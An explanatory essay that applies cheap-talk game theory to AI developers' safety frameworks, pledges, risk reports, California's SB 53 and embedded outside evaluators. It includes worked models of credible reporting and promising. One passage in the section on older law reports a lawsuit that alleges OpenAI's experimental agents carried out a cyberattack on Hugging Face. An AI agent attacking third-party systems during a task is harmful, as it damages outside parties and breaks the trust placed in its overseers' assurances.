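# When unenforced AI safety statements carry information

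## What developers say about safety and what makes a statement cheap talk

Developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the frontier of capability, publish policies on testing and safeguards, test results, and promises to slow down or stop if a model turns out to be too dangerous. Often nobody can hold them to the promises, and few people outside the company can check the results. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and since the early 1980s they have studied when listeners can learn something from them. Here the speaker is the developer, and the listeners are outsiders, including the public, regulators, investors, customers, recruits and anyone else who acts on a developer's words without seeing inside the company.

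One such promise comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July 8, and applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic promises that it will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and that it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has one. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic describes the whole policy as voluntary, and its board can change it. If a legislator, or an engineer with a job offer, had thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model, how much, if at all, should reading the promise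 change that estimate?

### Reports and pledges

Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR listed twelve, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included them for halting development. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more have joined since.

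Developers also publish what they find in testing, usually in a system card that accompanies a new model. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models. The latest, released on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15. Chief executives write essays as well, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes two from this year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

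Whether to believe a statement depends less on the type of document than on whether the statement concerns the present or the future. A report is a statement about what the developer already knows, such as how dangerous a model is, and it can be false on the day it appears. A pledge is about what the developer will do, so nobody can show that the developer has broken it until the time comes to keep it.

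Most frameworks contain both, and the grammar does not always show which is which. METR quotes a line from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025): "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. The sentence is worded as a description of company practice, but most readers will take it as a pledge. Some statements about the future are weaker than pledges. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will publicly grade its progress towards them.

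### The three conditions

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define the term as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. Farrell (1987) had used the same three adjectives for talk between firms deciding which of them should enter a market with room for only one.

In this definition, "costless" means only that sending the message does not in itself change what anyone gains or loses. Anthropic's promise of delay took some drafting and legal review, but a company with no intention of delaying could have made the same promise with just as little work. Whatever Anthropic gains or loses by the promise comes from what readers do in response. "Nonbinding" means that the speaker stays free to act otherwise. "Nonverifiable" means that no third party, such as a court, can establish whether the message is true. An outsider cannot see Anthropic's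 intentions, and would have trouble establishing whether the company believes it is in the lead, which is the condition for the promise to apply.

A statement that fails any of these conditions is not cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because a less careful developer would lose too much by copying it. Verifiable disclosure conveys information because the listener can check it, as when a developer hands its test records to an outside laboratory.

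### When a statement carries information

A statement carries information if a reasonable listener's beliefs differ after hearing it from what they were before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Call a developer careful if it will hold back a dangerous model and careless if it will not. Let *p* be the listener's initial probability that the developer is careful. Suppose that careful developers always make a certain pledge and that careless ones make it with probability *q*. After hearing the pledge, the listener should believe that the developer is careful with probability

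*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

For a listener who starts at 50%, the result depends entirely on the careless developers:

| How often careless developers make the pledge | Belief that the developer is careful, after the pledge |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% |

Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless developers. In the middle row, all the careful developers and 80 of the careless ones make the pledge, so 100 of the 180 who make it, or 56%, are careful. In the top row, every developer makes the pledge, so the listener learns nothing from it. The wording of a pledge matters only through its effect on *q*, so a more demanding text is better evidence only if it deters some careless developers.

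Silence is also evidence. On these assumptions, a developer that makes no pledge must be careless, so all 20 of the 200 developers that stay silent in the middle row are careless. In practice, silence is weaker evidence than this because some careful companies say nothing on their lawyers' advice. The reader's starting estimate also matters. Someone who initially gives the developer a 10% chance of being careful raises that to 36% after a pledge if careless developers make the pledge 20% of the time, but only to 12% if they make it 80% of the time. Two sensible people can therefore agree about how much a framework reveals and still disagree about the company because their starting estimates differ.

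The calculation does not explain why *q* would ever be less than 100%. If making a pledge takes no money or effort, a careless developer has no obvious reason to withhold it. The expense of a costly signal provides a reason, but with cheap talk the reason has to come from how listeners would respond. Outsiders who believed the pledge would have to do something that a careless developer does not want them to do.

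### What law and outside evaluators now reach

Some of what developers publish is no longer cheap talk, because California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, made it binding. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Only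 the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies to large developers and is capped at $1 million per violation.

The developer decides what the framework says. It must describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but it need not name any level of danger at which it will stop. It may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a pledge in the framework binds the developer only until the developer removes it.

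Developers also decide which document the legal duty applies to. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Breaking that commitment can now bring a penalty in California, although OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. Anthropic also has separate legal and voluntary documents. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to the risk levels it defines. Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead is in the voluntary document,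 so breaking it would probably not violate the legal one.

The ban on misleading statements may apply more broadly, since the statute does not limit it to any particular document. But it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely made a pledge and changed its mind two years later would have a strong defense. The ban therefore constrains reports much more than pledges.

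Gallagher writes that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. The Code is somewhat more specific about content. For example, one provision that METR reproduces requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

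Older law can also apply. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The case concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes on its cover, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its existing practice by giving assurances that it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring. These are so far only allegations, but they show that a developer cannot assume that a safety statement has no legal consequences just because no AI statute covers it.

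Outside evaluators address the remaining condition for cheap talk, that nobody can verify the message. Rubio-Licht reports that Amodei, in his essay, asked developers to grant "employee-like access" to teams that could check whether the developers keep to their safety practices and commitments. Some of this has since happened. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this kind of access. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements that give four organizations access within an agreed scope.

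An evaluator working inside a company can check whether the monitoring it describes is running and whether a model got the scores reported in its system card. She can establish that the company has kept its pledges so far, but not what it will do with a model that does not yet exist. She also cannot force the company to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools, including a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. The evaluator's access also depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic has made a commitment, itself unenforced, to a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

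At the end of 2026, most of the remaining cheap talk is about the future. It includes pledges in voluntary frameworks, the Seoul commitments, goals in safety roadmaps and executives' promises in essays. Large developers' reports on catastrophic risk are mostly no longer cheap talk, at least where a false statement might be discovered.

### Worthless words or evidence of intent

People who follow the industry disagree about what the remaining statements are worth. Skeptics think they are worth nothing, and Gallagher comes close to that view. Gallagher argues that a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that do not, so the pressure to weaken a commitment grows with the money at stake. The company under that pressure also writes the rule and judges whether it has complied. The argument is stronger because it does not accuse anyone of negligence. If competition eventually weakens every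 developer's commitments, even a sincere pledge predicts little about conduct, because the company will later face pressures that it did not face when it made the pledge.

The opposite view is that a public commitment reveals something about a company's intentions. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists public commitments to test AI models as one way a speaker can tie its own hands, since backing down would harm it politically, reputationally or financially. Anthropic also gives an internal reason. It expects published goals to act as a "forcing function" for safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The argument about backing down is sound as it applies to *q*, because the penalty falls only on developers that back down, so a careless developer has more to fear from making the pledge than a careful one. But the penalty has to outweigh what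 the careless developer gains while people believe the pledge, and if it does, the pledge is no longer quite cheap talk. A penalty that large is far from certain when the pledge may not come due for years and the company may amend it in the meantime.

Farrell and Rabin found a similar split among economists and thought both sides wrong. Some economists held that cheap talk could never be credible, because a speaker who faces no penalty for lying has no incentive to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin regard this as a verbal confusion. Talk does not affect payoffs directly, but people respond to it, and their responses do. A misled listener will make a mistake, and if the speaker and listener want similar enough things, the mistake hurts the speaker too. Even someone who lies whenever it benefits them will then often tell the truth. Other economists assumed that communication leads people to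 an efficient outcome. This is a bolder claim than that public pledges reveal intent, but it ignores the speaker's incentives in much the same way.

One result supports the skeptics. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which messages are unrelated to the truth and listeners ignore them, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In some games this is the only equilibrium, such as when the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the facts. Farrell and Rabin accept that babbling is always possible but doubt that people who share a language will settle into it when they have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" For Anthropic's promise, the answer depends on what the company gains if outsiders believe it will delay,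 and on whether a company that meant to press ahead would gain just as much.

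## Theory: what a developer can credibly report about danger

A report is simpler to analyze than a pledge because the facts are settled before the developer speaks. What outsiders can learn from it depends on how the response the developer wants from them changes with the truth.

### The job applicant and the employer

Farrell and Rabin introduce the subject with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job that suits someone with high ability, and an undemanding job that such a person would find boring and do badly. In one version, Sally wants the job that suits her. In the other, the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability.

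| Sally's ability | Job she gets | Sally's payoff if interests align | Sally's payoff if they conflict | Rayco's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High | Undemanding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Demanding | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | Undemanding | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The two versions differ only in Sally's payoff when her ability is low and she gets the demanding job. When that payoff is 0, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would get her the wrong job. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In this version, "my ability is high" and "my ability is low" are both self-signaling.

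When the number is 2, a low-ability Sally also claims high ability, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco's best choice is then to give every applicant the undemanding job, which yields it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. A high-ability Sally gets 0, and nothing she can say will change that. Rayco is also worse off, since it would average 2 if it knew each applicant's ability.

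A developer reporting to a regulator is in Sally's position, and the regulator is in Rayco's. If the developer would want a dangerous model held back, perhaps because an accident would ruin the company, it can report the danger and the regulator can believe it. If it wants to release the model whatever the danger, its statement that the model is safe gives the regulator no information, even when the statement is true. A more plausible developer does not want to release something disastrous, but would like somewhat lighter restrictions than outsiders would choose if they knew what it knows.

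### How much can survive a partial conflict

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a speaker can convey in this middle case. Applied to AI, the version economists use most represents a model's danger as a number *t* between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst anyone considers possible). Outsiders initially think every value equally likely. The developer learns *t* and sends a message, and outsiders then choose a level of restriction, *r*, on the same scale.

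Outsiders do best when the restriction *r* equals the danger *t*, and their loss from any other choice is (*r* − *t*)². The developer wants slightly less restriction, so its loss is (*r* − (*t* − *b*))². Both sides know *b*, the bias, which is the gap between the response the speaker wants and the one that is best for the listener. Squaring makes one large error much worse than several small ones. The developer's preferred restriction also rises with the danger, so if *b* is 0.05, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.9 wants a restriction of 0.85, not zero. How closely real companies fit this description is an empirical question, but a developer with no such concern about danger would be in the position of the second Sally.

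Exact reports cannot work in this game. If outsiders took every figure at face value, a developer with danger of 0.60 would report 0.55 and get exactly the restriction it wanted. Outsiders would anticipate this and add 0.05 to every figure, so the developer would report 0.50 instead. Whatever correction outsiders apply, the developer understates by that amount plus *b*, so the corrected figure is still too low by *b*.

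Farrell and Rabin point out that a message can be meaningful without being precise, so outsiders need not ignore all reports. If outsiders only ever draw one of a few conclusions, the next milder one may be so much milder that the developer does not want them to draw it, and the developer may then have no reason to understate the danger.

We can see which vague messages can work by dividing the scale into intervals and letting the developer reveal only which interval its model falls in. Outsiders who learn only the interval do best to set the restriction at its midpoint. For two neighboring intervals, one from *x* to *y* and the other from *y* to *z*, the messages therefore lead to restrictions of (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*y* + *z*)/2.

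A developer whose model sits exactly on the boundary, at *y*, must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred the milder one, so would developers slightly above the boundary, and they would lie. The boundary developer wants a restriction of *y* − *b*. Because losses grow equally in both directions, it is indifferent when that figure is halfway between the two midpoints:

*y* − *b* = ½ × [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2].

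Multiplying both sides by 4 and rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) − 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore narrower than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals whose widths add up to 1, the lowest has width 1/*N* + 2(*N* − 1)*b* and the highest has width 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b*. The highest must have a positive width, which requires

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Two messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. If the bias is 1/4 or more, only the babbling equilibrium exists, in which a single interval covers the whole scale. The next table gives the most informative outcome for several biases.

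| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Range covered by the most reassuring message | Outsiders' expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form, under assumptions much more general than squared losses and equal probabilities. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

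### A developer with a bias of one twentieth

With *b* = 1/20 the developer can send three messages, and the boundaries fall at 0.533 and 0.867.

| Message | Danger of the models it covers | Outsiders' restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Serious | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| Extreme | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The developer in the earlier example has a model at 0.60 and would like a restriction of 0.55. Reporting "serious" leads to a restriction of 0.70, which is 0.15 too strict, while reporting "mild" leads to 0.267, which is 0.283 too lax. The developer truthfully reports "serious" because the only available lie would put the restriction further from the one it wants.

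The three messages cut outsiders' expected squared error from 0.083, its value when they know nothing, to 0.016. The developer also gains, because its expected loss is always *b*², or 0.0025, higher than outsiders' and so falls from 0.086 to 0.018. If the developer could make exact reports believable, its expected loss would be only 0.0025. Before a company in this position knows how dangerous its next model will be, it therefore has a selfish reason to let someone check its figures.

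In this example, reassurances are less precise than admissions of danger. "Mild" covers a range four times as wide as "extreme" does, from harmless models to those in the middle of the scale. This is because developers are tempted to understate danger. A developer at the boundary of 0.533 would like a restriction of 0.483, but "serious" brings one that is 0.217 too strict. To keep such developers honest, "mild" must bring a restriction that is too lax for them by the same amount. That restriction is the midpoint of the "mild" range, so it can be that lax only if the range is wide.

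Much of the loss falls on developers with safe models. A company whose model has a danger level of 0.05 wants no restriction, but it faces a restriction of 0.267 because outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company at 0.50. A longer or more emphatic safety statement would not help, since the company at 0.50 could publish the same one.

The pattern reverses if the developer gains from seeming powerful. Suppose that more capable models are also more dangerous, and that the outsiders are investors deciding how much to put in. The developer now wants them to respond as if *t* were slightly higher than it is, and each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of the same size, the boundaries move to 0.133 and 0.467. An admission that the model is weak is then precise, while the most alarming message covers more than half the scale. An outsider therefore needs to know whether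 a developer wants its model to seem more or less dangerous before treating "this model may be dangerous" as an admission, because some developers would say it to make their models seem powerful.

The lesson about precision also assumes that the developer already knows how dangerous its model is. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) lets the speaker choose what to spend resources finding out before talking. A speaker who wants a higher response than the listener does can then be more precise when recommending high responses. Likewise, a developer that wants lighter restrictions than its listener does can be more precise when recommending light restrictions, which is the opposite of the result above. Since developers choose which tests to run and how thoroughly, the lesson is most reliable for dangers they cannot help knowing about.

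### Why outsiders might still ignore everything

Babbling, in which the developer's statements carry no information, is an equilibrium however small the bias. If outsiders always choose a restriction of 0.5, the developer loses nothing by publishing text unrelated to the truth, and outsiders are then right to ignore it. This holds even for the first Sally, whose interests match her employer's. With a bias of 1/20, there are three equilibria. They use one, two and three messages, and outsiders' expected squared errors are 0.083, 0.023 and 0.016 respectively.

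Applied economists usually assume the most informative outcome because Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the speaker learns the facts, both sides expect to do best under it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this reason compelling, because speakers who know the facts disagree about which outcome is best. For example, a developer with a model at 0.55 wants a restriction of 0.5 and gets it when no developer's statement carries information. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, objects that the argument from mutual benefit comes from the theory of cooperation and has no clear place in a game where each side acts alone.

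A better argument builds on the shared language that Farrell and Rabin invoke against babbling. In the formal theory, words have no meaning until the players give them one, so Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, instead assumed that listeners know what the words mean, and devised a test called neologism-proofness. Under this test, when a developer makes an unexpected statement, such as "our model's danger lies in this range," outsiders should believe it if the developers in that range, and no others, would gain from being believed. An equilibrium fails the test if such a credible statement exists, because some developer would make it and upset the equilibrium.

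Babbling fails when the bias is 1/20. Suppose that outsiders always choose a restriction of 0.5, and one developer announces that its model's danger is above 0.733. If outsiders believed this, they would raise the restriction to 0.867. A developer would prefer 0.867 to 0.5 exactly when its model's danger is above 0.733, so outsiders have no reason to doubt the announcement.

The three-message outcome also fails Farrell's test. Developers with dangers below 0.244 would gain by saying so if outsiders believed them and lowered the restriction from 0.267 to 0.122. Developers above that figure would not gain, so the claim is credible by Farrell's standard. But it would lose its credibility once the safest developers used it instead of "mild". "Mild" would then stand for dangers between 0.244 and 0.533 and bring a restriction of 0.389, so developers with dangers up to about 0.306 would also prefer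 to claim they were below 0.244, and the claim would no longer be true. Chen and colleagues note that in this standard version of the game, no outcome passes Farrell's test whenever there is more than one equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues' own test, "no incentive to separate," is less demanding. It considers only the speaker whom no other speaker wants to be mistaken for, which here is the developer of the most dangerous model possible. An outcome fails if that developer would rather prove how dangerous its model is than accept the response it gets in equilibrium. Its danger is 1 and it wants a restriction of 0.95, so proof would bring a restriction that is too strict by 0.05. Babbling brings one that is too lax by 0.45, and the two-message outcome brings one that is too lax by 0.15, so the developer would rather prove the danger and both outcomes fail. With three messages the restriction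 is 0.933, within 0.017 of what the developer wants, so it has no reason to prove anything. They show that only the most informative outcome passes, under a regularity condition that this game meets.

They also show that slightly more realistic assumptions lead to the same result. Suppose there is some chance that the speaker is always honest and some chance that the listener is credulous, or that lying carries a small penalty. As those chances or penalties shrink towards zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test, provided that speakers with higher values never send lower messages. In Kartik's earlier paper, speakers talk freely but also file a formal report, which carries a penalty if falsified. Even a tiny penalty rules out babbling whenever a more informative outcome exists. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk creates a penalty of this kind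 for developers, so the view that outsiders should ignore everything developers report is harder to defend than the pure theory suggests.

The more recent *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) does not assume a penalty for lying itself. It assumes that messages have an order everyone recognizes, such as "low," "moderate" and "high," and that both sides respect it. The analysis then discards, round by round, any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Under the same regularity condition, only the most informative outcome is left. Players who repeatedly adjust to each other's behavior also reach that outcome.

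They show that a speaker who wants a higher response uses only the highest messages on the scale. By the same logic, a developer with a bias of 1/20 and a ten-grade danger scale would use only the three mildest grades, and outsiders would learn to treat the third grade as a warning of extreme danger. The wording would be consistently too reassuring, but it would convey as much information as three accurate labels.

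Farrell and Rabin warn against assuming that people always communicate as much as their incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or as a well-paid manager who chooses between them. If she is manager, she and Rayco each get 3. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco gets −2. She reveals the right task in one equilibrium, but that equilibrium requires Rayco to misunderstand her if she refuses to say. She wants to refuse whichever task is right, so Rayco learns nothing from her refusal and does best to make her manager. Developers could keep silent too if they all preferred outsiders not to know. With a bias of 1/20 they do not, because the companies at both ends of the scale do badly when outsiders assume the average.

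The tests also have some predictive value. Lai and Lim (2018) found in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* that people play a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passes Farrell's test.

### When outsiders do not know the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows exactly how far the speaker's interests differ from her own. Outsiders rarely know that about an AI company. Investors have the same problem with stock analysts, some of whom want to inform their clients while others want to push up a share price. Morgan and Stocken (2003) study this problem in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*. They find that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible, even for an analyst who only wants to inform. Reports in coarse categories, like the ratings brokerages issue, arise in equilibrium without anyone imposing them.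 Under certain conditions, an analyst whose incentives align with investors' can credibly convey bad news, but can never credibly convey good news.

Suppose that half of developers are aligned with outsiders and want exactly the restriction outsiders would choose, while the other half want as little restriction as possible whatever the danger. Outsiders cannot tell which is which, and the second group always makes the most reassuring claim available. If an aligned developer reports a danger of 0.8, outsiders can believe the exact figure, because nobody seeking leniency would have reported it. But an aligned developer whose model has a danger of 0.1 cannot distinguish itself from the companies that would claim 0.1 regardless. Outsiders respond to all such reassuring claims with a restriction of 0.414, the average danger among everyone who makes them. Aligned developers can therefore credibly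 report their exact figures only when the danger is above 0.414.

Even if only a tenth of companies are biased, the response to a reassuring claim is still 0.24, more than twice what is warranted for a developer at 0.1. Outsiders discount that developer's claim because other companies would say the same thing, not because of its own record or wording. Uncertainty about bias therefore widens the credibility gap between admissions and reassurance, which already existed when outsiders knew the bias. However, Morgan and Stocken assume that an analyst with misaligned incentives is always biased in the same direction. If some developers gain by exaggerating the danger, because it makes their models look powerful, outsiders can no longer take bad news at face value either.

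### Several dangers, repeated reports and blunt responses

The game has a single scale of danger, while a real model might help with cyberattacks, with biological weapons or with neither. Having more than one danger to report on can make communication easier. Suppose there are two independent dangers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and outsiders set a separate restriction for each. If the developer reports only which danger is greater, outsiders choose 2/3 for that one and 1/3 for the other, the average values of the larger and the smaller of two such numbers. Lying would swap the two restrictions, leaving their total unchanged but putting the heavier one on the smaller danger. A developer with the same bias on both dangers therefore prefers to tell the truth however large that bias is, even above 1/4, where no report on a single danger could be believed. Outsiders' expected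 squared error on each danger falls by a third, from 0.083 to 0.056. The comparison becomes less reliable if the developer cares more about one restriction than the other, as a company selling a cybersecurity product might.

*Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, a theoretical paper about listeners who cannot cut off communication, argues that further rounds of talk can make it harder to sustain messages that lump several cases together. Suppose the bias is 1/20, a developer reports "mild" on Monday, and outsiders ask for more detail on Tuesday. The "mild" range, from 0 to 0.533, has room for two further messages, split at 0.367, which lead to restrictions of 0.183 and 0.450. A developer just above 0.533 wants a restriction of about 0.483. Without Tuesday's question, it would have honestly reported "serious" on Monday, because "mild" led to a restriction that was far too lax. If it expects the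 question, it can say "mild" on Monday and obtain 0.450 on Tuesday, so the boundary at 0.533 no longer holds. This matters for companies that publish risk reports several times a year and answer questions about them, because the vagueness that kept the first report honest may not last.

Outsiders in the game can also set any level of restriction. If they could do nothing, the developer would have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. But outsiders who can only permit a model or ban it may learn something from developers whose reports would otherwise be uninformative. For example, a bias of 0.3 is too large for any communication when outsiders can choose any level of restriction. If the only options are no restriction and a complete ban, the developer prefers the ban once its model's danger exceeds 0.8. It will then admit the danger, because otherwise the model would be released without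 any restriction. Outsiders who hear no admission infer an average danger of 0.4 and permit the model, as the developer expected. With only these two options, reports can be informative up to a bias of 1/2. Outsiders who can choose any level lose this information because they would respond to reassurance with a moderate restriction, which a developer with a very dangerous model finds quite acceptable.

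Evidence changes the outcome most, but only if it proves an upper limit on danger. Chen and colleagues considered what happens if speakers can prove part of what they know. Applied to AI, suppose that a developer could prove an upper limit equal to its model's true level of danger. The company with the safest model would do so to avoid being restricted as if its model were of average danger. Outsiders would then think worse of the companies that had proved nothing, and the next safest would follow, until every company had revealed its exact position. Proof of a lower limit, also equal to the true level, does far less. It rules out babbling and the other less informative outcomes, but leaves the most informative cheap-talk outcome unchanged. Developers can prove a lower limit more easily, because one successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but repeated failures don't prove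 that it can't.

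## Theory: when a promise about future conduct is believable

Reporting how dangerous a model is does not change the danger. But a developer that makes a pledge still has to choose whether to keep it, and other people's responses to the pledge can affect that choice. If a company promises to hold back a dangerous model and its rivals respond by holding back theirs, the company loses less by keeping its word than it would if they did not. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, distinguishes talk that conveys private information from talk that announces intentions, and judges that announcing intentions matters more in most applications.

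*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to overpower them. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the speaker will uphold, and describes two ways to make one. The country could convey that it would not want to overpower anyone, or it could change its options and incentives so that it could not do so or would not gain from it. Cheap talk cannot remove an option or put money at stake, so a pledge that is only cheap talk has to work either by revealing what the speaker wants or by prompting responses that give the speaker a reason to keep it. Farrell and Rabin provide a test for each of these two mechanisms.

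### Two tests for a promise

In the paper's first example of talk about intentions, Susan and Roberto want to eat together but are driving separately. Their town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the railroad station. If they meet at a good restaurant they get 3 each, and if they meet at the station they get 1 each. Someone who eats alone gets 0 at a good restaurant and −2 at the station.

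Susan tells Roberto, "I'm off to Eatery 2." He can first assess this as he would a report. The message is self-signaling because she wants him to believe it if she is going there, but not if she is going somewhere else, since he would then go to the wrong place.

Roberto can also ask whether Susan would have a reason to go to Eatery 2 once she thought he believed her. She would, because he would be there and she would get 3 instead of 0. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. This test doesn't apply to reports, since believing that a model is safe does not make it safe. Susan's message passes both tests, so Roberto can rely on it even if he thinks she would lie whenever it suited her. Without it, they might both have gone to the station because it was the obvious meeting place.

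The prisoner's dilemma is the opposite case. Susan and Roberto now work on a joint project, and each chooses how much effort to put in. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Suppose Susan promises high effort. Low effort earns her 1 more whatever Roberto does, so she has no reason to keep the promise even if he believes it. She also gains 2 from his high effort whatever she does, so she would make the promise whether or not she meant it. The promise therefore fails both tests. Even if Roberto believed her, he would earn more from low effort. Both choose low effort and earn 6 each, although they would earn 7 each if both chose high effort.

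Farrell and Rabin conclude that a credible promise must be self-committing. They add that people in experiments often act as if they dislike letting down someone who cooperates, which makes talk more useful than we would expect from the payoffs alone. Two AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if each gains by releasing early, no matter what the other does. In that case, promises between them will not slow either one unless their leaders dislike letting each other down.

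### Aumann's objection

Some promises pass one test but fail the other. Suppose Artemis and Calliope each choose whether to hunt stag, which takes two hunters, or rabbits, which one can catch alone. In each pair of payoffs, Artemis's is listed first.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she herself intends to hunt rabbits. With no competition for the rabbits, Artemis gets 8 instead of 7.

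Artemis may hunt rabbits even though 9 is available, because hunting stag is a gamble. If Calliope hunts stag with probability *s*, Artemis expects 9*s* from stag and 8*s* + 7(1 − *s*), or 7 + *s*, from rabbits. Stag is better only if *s* is above 7/8. If Artemis thinks there is an 80% chance that Calliope will trust her, she would therefore hunt rabbits, but would still promise to hunt stag in the hope of getting 8 instead of 7.

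The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, as when both hunt stag. Aumann argued that agreeing on such an outcome does not make it happen, because Artemis would propose it whatever she planned to do. Clark, Kay and Sefton sum up the listener's reasoning as "He would say that anyway" in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997).

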